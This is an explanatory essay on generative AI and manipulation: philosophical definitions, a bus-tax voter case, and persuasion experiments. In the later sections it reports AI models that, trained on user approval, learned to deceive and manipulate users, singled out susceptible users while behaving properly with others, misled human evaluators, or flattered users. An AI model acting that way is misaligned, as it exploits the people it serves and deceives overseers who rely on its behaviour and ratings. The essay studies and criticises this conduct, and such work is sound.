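# Generative AI, Persuasion and Manipulation: Ethical and Legal Questions

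## What it means to influence an evaluation, and how generative AI does it

Generative AI is software that learns the patterns in very large collections of text, images or sound and then produces new material of the same kind. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models. Hundreds of millions of people come across AI-generated content every day, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Some of that content affects what people think of a candidate, a policy, a product or themselves. Legislators have begun to regulate such influence although philosophers disagree about when it is acceptable, and both groups need to know what it acts on.

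### Evaluations, held and expressed

An evaluation is a judgement that something is good or bad, better or worse than an alternative, or worth choosing. Psychologists call it an attitude. It differs from a factual belief because knowing the facts does not settle it. A voter in a town deciding on a tax to pay for more buses may know what the tax will cost her household, how many minutes the new routes will save and who rides the buses now. She still has to decide whether the buses are worth the money. Her neighbour may have the same information and disagree with her because he worries more about his rent than about people without cars.

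Facts do affect the answer. If she learns that the council's passenger forecast was double the realistic figure, she will probably think less of the tax. So anyone who wants to change her evaluation can try to change what she believes about the buses, or how much weight she gives to what she already believes. This limits how well accuracy checks can police AI persuasion. A fact-checker can catch a false passenger figure, but a message that keeps drawing her attention back to her rent may contain nothing to check.

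The evaluation a person holds can also differ from the one she expresses in a vote, a purchase, a rating or a review. People buy the first item on a list because it came first, and they post reviews kinder than their real opinion. AI can be used to influence either the evaluation people hold or the one they express. A seller needs the sale, and may care much less whether the customer still likes the product a month later.

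Researchers accordingly measure different things. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) asked British adults how far they agreed with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot, to try to measure the views they held. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured a choice. Participants picked a book from a real eBook catalogue to receive afterwards, and the experimenters recorded whether it was a sponsored title. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both beliefs and behaviour, which seems the better design because one can change without the other.

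### The vocabulary of influence

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, values or does through communication and without force. Rational persuasion offers relevant and accurate reasons, which the person can examine and reject. A campaigner who shows our voter the real cost of the bus tax and the real timetable is persuading rationally.

Manipulation is influence that works against a person's reasoning and is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. If a campaigner hints to a voter that her friends will drop her unless she votes yes to a tax, most people would call it manipulation. Deception means getting someone to believe something false, for example that the tax will lapse after a year. Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, as when an employer promises to sack anyone who votes no.

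Usage varies, which can mislead readers who move between fields. Some philosophers use "persuasion" by itself to mean only rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, use the word broadly, partly because a person or chatbot told to change someone's mind will probably mix sound arguments with tricks. They also treat deception as a form of manipulation and include cases in which nobody meant to mislead, such as a model making up a statistic, although in everyday speech deception usually requires intent.

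The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that someone might use on another person when reasons have failed, including charm, guilt, nagging and exaggeration, and concedes that not everyone will count all ten as manipulation. A book chapter, *An Elusive Concept* (2025), raises the suspicion that no definition will ever capture the idea. For AI, the awkward case is the selective use of facts, a subtler tactic that Jones and Bergen mention in passing. A chatbot might tell our voter twenty true things that all favour the bus tax.

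### How a language model becomes persuasive

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage of development, the developer has the model predict an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. Much human writing aims to persuade, so the model learns the patterns of persuasion. It also takes in far more information than any one person could, including obscure facts and the usual replies to obscure objections.

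Post-training then turns the raw model into a usable product. The developer may give it examples of good conversations to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). Or people may compare its answers, and the developer then adjusts the model towards the kind they preferred (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Finally, there is the prompt, the text a model receives when someone uses it. A company that deploys a chatbot can put its own instructions in the prompt, ahead of anything the user types, and the user usually doesn't see them.

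Each of these stages offers a way to make a model more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues tried several. Their simplest method was the one-line instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Other prompts told the model to tell stories, to recast the issue in moral terms, or to supply facts and evidence. Of these, the prompt to supply facts and evidence moved opinions most. They also fine-tuned some models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no reliable difference.

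A more elaborate method did work, at least on models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a second model, called a reward model, that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. With this addition, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

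The reward model scores only how far an opinion is likely to move, so a misleading reason scores as high as a good one that moves the reader equally far. This process can produce a manipulative chatbot without anyone intending it. Ordinary post-training may carry a milder form of the same risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for answers people like may reward it for manipulating them.

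### Four routes of influence

In the most familiar case, a campaign or a firm uses AI to write its messages, then sends them out as before, by advert, letter or post. AI lets it produce many more versions. Jake Teeny, a marketing researcher whose work with Sandra Matz is the subject of Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), calls this "the industrialization of influence". He gives the example of a politician who has made hundreds of statements. An AI tool could show each voter only the statement closest to that voter's values, without saying anything false. Private citizens can also use AI to persuade. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote themselves.

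A chatbot can also argue with a person directly. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used AI systems to hold text-message conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a campaign loads the system with approved material and instructions for engaging voters, and the system can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. The West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi used it in his campaign, though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some of these bots imitate the candidate's manner, and that the information they collect about each voter shapes later messages. Some people who work in political texting told NPR that texts are a limited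 and annoying tool, and that AI will not improve them.

An assistant that slants its answers or writing suggestions without anyone having asked it to persuade is harder to spot. Our voter might ask a chatbot to explain the bus tax, or to help her write a letter to the local paper, and its help might favour one side. In one experiment summarised by Bengio and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about social media for about five minutes with suggestions from a biased assistant. Their views shifted, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. Here the evaluation a person holds is hard to separate from the one she expresses, because the assistant supplies words for her to put forward as her own.

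A chatbot's slant may come from its training data or its developer's choices, and outsiders now compete to influence it. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, an American group that encourages people to stand for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines has a system to promote, so "immense" may be an exaggeration. Still, a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate probably does not suspect that the candidate has tried to influence the answer.

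Finally, a company may have a commercial interest in what users of its companion or shopping agent choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* distinguishes a mild way of acting on that interest from a strong one. In one condition, the shopping chatbot put sponsored books first in a row of recommendations but kept their original, neutral descriptions. In another, the layout was the same, but the model had explicit instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

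Real products have so far been more open than that second condition, at least according to their makers. OpenAI's announcement *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) introduces a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a ChatGPT user who clicks on an advert can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The company promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts do not change ChatGPT's own answers, and it says elsewhere that it always labels them. Users can learn from a label who is paying, but not what instructions the agent has.

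Companion apps offer friendship or romance to tens of millions of people, and their makers may be selling nothing except more time with the companion. Bengio and colleagues report that products optimised to keep users engaged can foster psychological dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. Such an app may influence how the user evaluates herself, or how much she thinks she needs the app.

### What is new

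Little of this is new on its own. Canvassers have long talked to voters on the doorstep, shopkeepers remember their regulars, and front groups have long hidden who paid for a leaflet. A single AI system can do all of these things at once for a great many people, and that combination has no obvious precedent in older advertising or propaganda.

One way generative AI can influence an evaluation is through conversation. Unlike a poster, a chatbot can answer objections, and it can drop an argument that is failing and try another. Jones and Bergen point out that it can also hold an argument back until it has learned enough about the person to present it well. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with a model shifted opinions more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

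Generative AI has also made messages cheaper to write, but it is easy to overrate how much this matters. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, as Bengio and colleagues note, and AI lowers that cost much less. A campaign with ten thousand free drafts must still pay to reach ten thousand voters. A company whose assistant people already open every day doesn't have to pay to reach them, so slanted answers and sponsored agents may turn out to matter more than the mass-produced propaganda that dominated early worries.

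Generative AI systems can also use what people have told them before. People often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, Teeny observes, and a record of the conversation remains. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* says that its advertising system uses the current conversation to select adverts and, depending on the user's country and settings, may also use their wider ChatGPT history. Experiments conflict on how much such knowledge adds to persuasion.

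The least familiar difference is that generative AI can influence people without anyone having intended it to. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that these systems invite people to experience their output as if someone had meant it, even when they know that no one did. A slanted answer about the bus tax may come from a campaign, an advertiser or a developer, or it may be an accident of the training data. Klenk asks how we should judge influence when no identifiable human intention accounts for it. This is difficult in both ethics and law, where judgments usually take into account what the persuader was trying to do.

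If a persuader may have no intentions and may say only true things, what counts as manipulation, and why is it wrong when it is wrong? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these two questions but shows how an answer to one limits the answers to the other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and who also holds that it is always wrong, has to condemn all charm and all nagging by parents. A further question is what the law may do about manipulation. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulative AI will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. A rule strict enough to block a chatbot that manipulates voters might also block one that simply argues well.

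## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Philosophers have defined manipulation in at least half a dozen incompatible ways. One case is enough to bring out most of their disagreements. Suppose that the campaign for the bus tax hires a chatbot to win over our voter. She knows that the campaign runs it. In the weeks before the vote, it sends her the following:

1. Accurate figures: what the tax will cost her household, how many minutes the new routes will save, and how many people ride the buses now.
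2. One-sided figures, also accurate, which cover the minutes and the riders and leave out the cost.
3. A vivid true story about a hospital cleaner who walks home for an hour after her shift because the last bus leaves at ten.
4. A false claim that the tax will lapse after a year.
5. An appeal to her loneliness, which the chatbot has inferred from her past chats. A yes vote, it tells her, will make her part of a town where people look after each other. It doesn't mention the inference.
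6. Forty claims about buses on the night before the vote, all true and relevant, and far more than she has time to check.
7. The same request for her vote every evening, until she gives in and promises it.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They consider an influence hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in that person's decision-making.

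The appeal to loneliness fits this definition best. Our voter reads a warm message about community without knowing that a program has searched her old conversations and found that she is lonely, so she can't ask herself whether loneliness is a good reason to vote for a tax. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on their own motives, an influence they don't notice escapes that reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as the main attraction of the view.

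The false claim also counts as hidden, because a lie works only while she fails to recognise it. The one-sided figures are harder to classify, because she knows a campaign sent them and could look up the cost in a minute.

Manipulation does not have to be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone every night hides nothing, yet most people would call that sort of nagging manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds two more cases. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of baking biscuits, and the buyers know why. A website makes a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they know why it is difficult. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is obvious, as is that of a campaign that openly wants people's votes.

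Klenk also thinks the definition covers too much, because much of what affects our decisions escapes our notice and does no harm. He asks whether what must stay hidden is the outcome the persuader wants, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message came about. If it is the last, all unlabeled AI-written text is manipulation, which can't be right. He also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation ends once people can see it, the burden falls on victims to become more alert. That is a fair worry about policy, but a correct definition can still encourage bad policy.

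### Influence that undermines reason

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this means none of the seven messages is manipulative, because our voter reads and thinks about all of them.

Manipulation could be defined more broadly, as any non-rational influence on a decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", but if every non-rational influence counts as a perversion, the definition covers far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may teach a smoker nothing new and still don't seem manipulative. *An Elusive Concept* gives the example of smiling at the clerk at the counter. The cleaner's story would also count as manipulation,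 because it gives our voter no new figure and only makes her feel what it is like to have no bus. Yet a decision that ignored that would surely be a worse one. We could exclude the story by counting fitting emotions as reasons, but we would then have to say which emotions are fitting, and that is close to the question we began with.

Two more recent accounts define manipulation without reference to bypassing. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Massimo Renzo, the manipulator uses someone's rational capacities to interfere intentionally with her efforts to respond to her reasons. The forty claims show why this is an improvement. Each is relevant and true, and the message works because our voter takes claims seriously. *An Elusive Concept* lists this tactic, an overload of relevant information, among many ways to manipulate. Renzo's account probably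 covers the nightly requests as well, because he includes cases in which a person does what she has reason to do but for the wrong reason.

But people have several kinds of reasons. Our voter may have a selfish reason to vote no, because she drives to work, and a moral reason to vote yes. The cleaner's story helps her respond to the moral reason and may distract her from the selfish one. We can't say whether the story undermines her reasoning until we know which reasons count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of definition as hard to assess until that is settled.

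### Tricks and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Claudia Mills describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the person falls short of the standards in ways that are typically against their own interests, or likely to be in the circumstances.

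This easily explains what is wrong with the false claim, and also with the appeal to loneliness, since being lonely has little to do with whether a bus tax is worth the money. The standard for attention is perhaps the most useful part for judging AI, because it lets us criticise a chatbot that never says anything false. If the cost matters to the decision and the chatbot keeps our voter's attention on the minutes saved, it may be manipulating her with accurate figures.

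Philosophers who take this view disagree about whose standards apply. Noggle's early account and Mills's go by what the influencer believes, while Jason Hanna thinks we should ask whether the belief or reason really is faulty. Suppose a campaign manager sincerely but wrongly tells a voter that the tax will lapse after a year. He has made an honest mistake by Mills's test, but he may have manipulated the voter by Hanna's. A chatbot makes the disagreement worse because it may have no beliefs about the tax.

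The nightly requests are a counterexample here as well. By the fourteenth evening, our voter is just tired of being asked. She believes nothing false about the tax, and the chatbot hasn't tricked her into any unsuitable feeling.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King considered cases like this in their 1986 work on consent in medicine. In their example, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has neither persuaded nor coerced him, and they call this kind of influence manipulation. The nightly requests fit this description, but a lie doesn't because it puts no pressure on anyone. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

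An obvious repair is to count influence as manipulation if it fits either account. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Zachary Kenton and colleagues did it for AI in 2021. Their definition covers bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, because they held that a broader definition makes for a safer system, though they conceded that theirs might be too broad. Klenk's practical objection is that a remedy for one kind of manipulation may do nothing about another. For example, a disclaimer can expose a hidden influence, but it won't stop a chatbot from nagging. A buyer who read "non-manipulative" on a product also wouldn't know which kind of manipulation the maker meant.

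In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that tricks and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. A trick leads to a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Pressure leads to akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. If our voter still thinks the tax is a bad deal on the fourteenth evening but promises her vote because she is worn out, she has made the second kind of mistake.

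But she might sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth a promise. Then she has made no mistake, and it seems to follow that the chatbot didn't manipulate her, although it did exactly what it did in the other case. That is hard to accept. Shlomo Cohen, who wrote *An Elusive Concept*, also doubts that pressure works through akrasia. The question is still open, and the Journal of Practical Ethics has given a special issue to the debate between the two.

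### Indifference, and doubts about defining

Klenk considers influence manipulative when the persuader aims to be effective and doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. If a fraudster has an AI system write to a parent while posing as their child in trouble, Noggle would stress the intention to trick the parent, while Klenk would stress that the fraudster would have used whatever worked.

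A campaign that had read Hackenburg and colleagues, whose prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, might have its chatbot send accurate figures only because they persuade, and switch to appeals to loneliness as soon as those worked better. Klenk's test would then, surprisingly, count even the most innocent of the seven messages as manipulative, although its figures are all true and useful. Some readers will conclude that the test is wrong. But it has some merit, because the voter was lucky to receive accurate figures and has no reason to rely on the sender tomorrow.

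Klenk himself sees a related danger. Because generative AI produces text with no built-in concern for truth, all of it might count as manipulative, which "would not be at all helpful". He also grants that somebody still has to work out what is involved in revealing reasons.

Other philosophers think the search for a definition is a mistake. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that we associate the word "manipulation" with a loose set of features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, and that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Cohen develops this view at book length. He argues that to call an influence manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How far we see it that way depends on features such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, getting into the person's head, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people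 expect in the situation. The appeal to loneliness has nearly all of these features, the nightly requests have some, and the accurate figures have hardly any.

This account matches how people talk better than any of the definitions does. It is also very broad. *An Elusive Concept* counts setting your own alarm clock ten minutes fast as manipulation. A regulator who has to decide whether a particular message is lawful will get little help from a scale with no clear boundary. Barnhill suggests instead naming the particular feature that bothers us and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law, so long as it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate.

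### What the definitions imply about the seven messages

None of these philosophers had this chatbot in mind, and some verdicts in the table are debatable. The verdicts are based on the assumption that the campaign knows its claim about the tax lapsing is false. The last column gives a distance from clear cases of manipulation because Ackerman and Cohen reject a yes-or-no answer.

| Message | Hidden influence | Undermines reason | Trickery | Pressure | Induced mistake | Indifference | No definition |
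|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate figures | No | No | No | No | No | Depends | Far |
| One-sided figures | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Probably | Middling |
| Vivid true story | No | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | Fairly far |
| False claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Appeal to loneliness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Very close |
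| Forty claims | No | Yes | Depends | No | Depends | Yes | Fairly close |
| Nightly requests | No | Probably | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Fairly close |

The false claim and the appeal to loneliness are manipulation under every account except the pressure account, and most of its defenders would say that these two messages are manipulation of another kind. So the dispute over definitions matters less for the worst cases than its length suggests.

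A company that defined manipulation as hidden influence could build a chatbot that disclosed everything about itself and still wore people down with the nightly requests. Similarly, a company that checked only for false statements, or only for pressure, would allow the forty claims.

Only the definition based on pressure clearly settles whether the one-sided figures, which are probably what real campaigns send most, are manipulative. Otherwise, the answer depends largely on what our voter can expect. We don't usually say that a barrister manipulates a jury by leaving out the other side's evidence, because another barrister will present it. Our voter may hear only from this chatbot. Or she may get the figures from an assistant she thinks is neutral, and so not suspect that anything has been left out, as she would with a campaign.

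The campaign has to put even accurate figures in some order, and a message that opens with the cost will leave a different impression from one that opens with the minutes saved. We can still object if the campaign picks the order most likely to mislead. A defender might reply that some selection is unavoidable. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better option, have made a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for the same job out through the closing doors.

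### Manipulation without a manipulator

So far the campaign has known what its chatbot was doing. Now suppose the campaign told the chatbot only to win as many votes as possible, and the chatbot arrived at the appeal to loneliness by trial and error. Nobody at the campaign has read the message or would have thought of it.

Several of the definitions require intent, which makes them hard to apply here. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to make someone fall short of a standard, Renzo's requires intentional interference, and Gorin's requires that the failure to track reasons be deliberate. The campaign intended to win votes, not to exploit anyone's loneliness, and whether the chatbot intends anything is disputed. Read strictly, these definitions imply that no manipulation took place, even though our voter received the same words.

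Klenk points to the already common use of automated A/B testing on websites, in which software shows different designs to different visitors and then installs the one that sells most. The winning design may contain a trick that the website's owner never asked for and hasn't noticed. Klenk would still say that the owner acts manipulatively, because the owner didn't care how the design got its results. When no person's attitude seems to explain a message, Klenk suggests asking what function it has. By that test, a "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to tell them what is worth watching, whatever anyone intended.

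In 2024, Klenk discussed language models tuned to influence people as a future possibility. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that closely fits his description, scoring replies only by how much they were likely to shift an opinion.

We could also define manipulation by its effect alone, without reference to the persuader. By this test, something has manipulated our voter if she ends up with a false belief or a misplaced emotion. The test needs no theory of machine minds, but it counts every honest error as manipulation, including a chatbot's mistake about the timetable. Klenk avoids the problem by requiring that the influence aim at a goal, in the loose sense in which an automated system can have one.

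Klenk's account seems the best of the three for AI, but it is difficult to apply because someone has to find out why a system produced one message and not another. Klenk proposes working out what the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a gap between that and the real output as a sign of indifference. An investigator could run this comparison on a language model by asking the same model to help the same voter weigh up the tax. If the appeal to loneliness disappeared, that would suggest indifference. But the tax's cost would probably also reappear among the figures, so the test would flag any chatbot that argues for one side. The investigator would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

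AI systems can learn to mislead people without being instructed to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The models learned to deceive and manipulate users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Further safety training helped in some experiments but made the manipulation subtler in others.

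The users in those experiments were language models, which is a real limitation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) used human evaluators who had limited time to check answers. After training on human approval, the models became better at convincing them that wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

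It would be odd to say that OpenAI intended to flatter anybody, so a definition that requires an intention to mislead gives us no grounds for calling the episode manipulation. On Klenk's account it is a fairly clear case of manipulation, because the training rewarded responses that pleased people, and whether a response pleases someone is a poor indicator of whether it gives her good reasons.

Developers could try to train models not to manipulate by having people mark manipulative outputs. Klenk doubts this would work, because people are poor at spotting manipulation and their judgements sometimes differ strikingly from the definitions that philosophers defend. The words alone may not show whether an output is manipulative either. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

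### The definitions AI researchers use

People who test AI systems need definitions before philosophers agree on them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers a pair that several later researchers have built on. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and it included Daniel Susser, who helped develop the hidden-influence view.

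Both of their definitions cover outputs that are likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. An output is rationally persuasive if it does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Because the definitions refer to likely effects, a tester can judge a chatbot's output without deciding whether the chatbot, or anyone else, meant to manipulate.

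El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. They argue that manipulating someone is a process harm because it fails to respect her autonomy. It may also lead to a harmful outcome, as when a chatbot persuades a lonely person that he has no friends and he goes on to hurt himself. Rational persuasion can lead to a harmful outcome too. In their example, someone follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Our voter would suffer only a process harm if the false claim won her over and the buses turned out to suit her, and only an outcome harm if the accurate figures won her over and the council then wasted the money.

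The definitions leave some gaps. Loneliness is neither a bias nor a heuristic in the ordinary sense, so the fifth message counts as manipulation only if we stretch those words. The one-sided figures are relevant facts and might pass as rational persuasion, unless leaving out the cost amounts to misrepresentation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, because much real persuasion mixes the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound research and shames the client about his body in the same session.

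Judging outputs one at a time leaves a further gap. The fourteen nightly requests are harmful together, though each is harmless alone. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that persuasion over long interactions can proceed in steps too small to notice. A tester who applied their definition to single messages would miss this gradual persuasion.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* turns this framework into something researchers can count. For harm from the process, a second language model read the chatbot's replies and looked for eight cues:

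- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning people
- making the user doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Human annotators had labelled a sample of conversations, and the researchers used their labels to check the model's judgement.

The study counts cues in the chatbot's replies, but it defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, and a cue in a text can't show that anything was deliberate. The researchers found cues in 8.8% of replies even when they gave the chatbot a hidden goal without telling it to use manipulative tactics. It is unclear whether those replies were manipulation by the study's own definition. In practice the count includes cues whether or not they were intended, which is probably right.

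To assess harm from the outcome, the researchers measured how far people changed their beliefs and behaviour. They couldn't ethically do participants real harm, so they used any change in the direction the chatbot argued for as a proxy. They call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments may have produced some of the change. A large effect therefore doesn't show that manipulation caused it, or that anyone was harmed. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, by comparison, applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

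The list of cues would cover some of the campaign's messages. The claim that the tax will lapse might count as a false promise, and the appeal to loneliness might count as pressure to conform if it hinted that everyone else was voting yes. None of the eight cues covers an overload of true claims, a request repeated every night, or omission. The experiment's design also made omission hard to study, because every participant received material that favoured one side, even those in the comparison group, who read information cards instead of talking to a chatbot. The study can show how often a chatbot tries to frighten or shame a voter, but not what difference it makes when the chatbot leaves out the cost of the buses.

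## The case that targeting evaluations violates autonomy

Suppose the appeal to loneliness works. Our voter votes yes, the council opens the routes, and she likes the buses and makes friends on them. Many people would still think the campaign had wronged her, even though it did her no harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The usual explanation of the wrong is that the campaign interfered with her autonomy, her capacity to form values and make choices through her own reasoning.

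It is possible to take this too far and object to any attempt to change what a person values. That would condemn her neighbour for arguing with her about rents. A more defensible argument concerns how the change comes about:

1. People govern their own lives only if they can think their choices through and, on reflection, accept the values and reasons behind those choices as their own.
2. Evaluations are a large part of what people reason from. They settle what counts as a reason for someone, and how much it weighs.
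3. If a persuader changes someone's evaluation by working on her weaknesses, or by whatever method is most effective regardless of whether it gives her good reasons, she has not formed the new evaluation through her own reasoning.
4. The persuader has therefore violated her autonomy, even if the new evaluation is correct or makes her better off.
5. Violating someone's autonomy is wrong unless something more important justifies it.
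6. AI systems that campaigns and companies tune to change evaluations can work in the way premise 3 describes, on a great many people at once.

It follows that using AI systems in this way is wrong unless something more important justifies it.

Premise 1 combines two conditions that philosophers often place on autonomy. Competence is the ability to think about a choice, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity means identifying with one's values and goals after critical reflection. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept both conditions but interpret them generously. Emotions and convictions count as part of deliberation, and a person needn't examine every motive as long as she is able to. Our voter can be autonomous even if she votes from habit, or grew up in a family that always supported public transport.

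### What manipulation does to a person's reasoning

Philosophers have defended different parts of premises 3 and 4. Joseph Raz contrasted manipulation with coercion, writing that manipulation perverts the way a person forms preferences. An employer who threatens to sack anyone who votes no takes away an acceptable option, and his employees know what they have lost. When the chatbot appeals to our voter's loneliness, she can still vote either way without penalty, so anyone who measured her freedom by counting her options would find it intact. The weak point in Raz's claim is the word "perverts", because we can apply it only if we already know what a healthy way of forming preferences looks like.

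Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators need a person's ability to respond to reasons, so they don't switch it off. The campaign uses our voter's own deliberation to carry out its plan, which works only if she reads the message, thinks about belonging, and draws the conclusion the campaign wants.

Renzo takes this to be a special way of using a person as a means. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat anyone's humanity merely as a means, and rational agency is central to what he meant by humanity. On Renzo's account, manipulators use a person's rational agency in this way, and good intentions don't excuse them. If a friend manipulates our voter into reaching a goal she has set for herself, the friend has still imposed on her the end of reaching it, and hasn't left her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This seems right if the friend never asked her, but it is less convincing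 if she had told the friend to stop her from smoking again, whatever it took.

A Kantian argument can easily rule out too much. Kant's picture of rational agency was very intellectual, and if respecting people meant addressing only their intellect, the true story about the hospital cleaner would be as disrespectful as the appeal to loneliness. A defender of Renzo's version can avoid this result, since the story may help our voter respond to reasons she really has. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives a Kantian argument too, but adds the welfarist argument that manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Our voter presumably knows more about her rent and her journeys than the campaign does. A reader who doubts that autonomy matters for its own sake can still accept the welfarist argument.

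Claudia Mills wrote in a 1995 article about politics that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers", and that a bad reason may move someone as well as a good one. Her description fits well with the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built. But unlike Mills's manipulator, the model does not know when a reason is bad, so the complaint has to be against the people who used it to choose replies only for their effect on opinion.

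Susser and colleagues are more concerned with what manipulation does to a person's understanding of herself. They think hidden influence can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, or make them act for reasons that aren't really theirs. Personal data makes both easier, because it reveals an individual's particular weaknesses. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist's adverts go only to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the hours when they are probably at their lowest. They also cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it had never used this to target adverts. A teenager who responded to an advert targeted this way could explain her choice, but her explanation would leave out the main cause.

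They imagine a man who has fought a bad habit all his life and wakes up one day without it. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him. In the same way, they argue, a well-meaning manipulator who gets someone to eat better and exercise makes him healthier but also "opaque to himself". This might not matter much if it happened once or twice, but they worry that it will become an ordinary part of life, and that elections will then no longer register people's independent judgements, as they are supposed to.

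They also claim that people who discover the manipulation feel played. The *Introduction and overview of chapters* to a 2022 book on online manipulation describes people who instead feel confused or powerless, or shrug at yet another scandal, whereas a human manipulator would have made them angry. If that is right, we can't rely on public outrage to show where autonomy is under threat.

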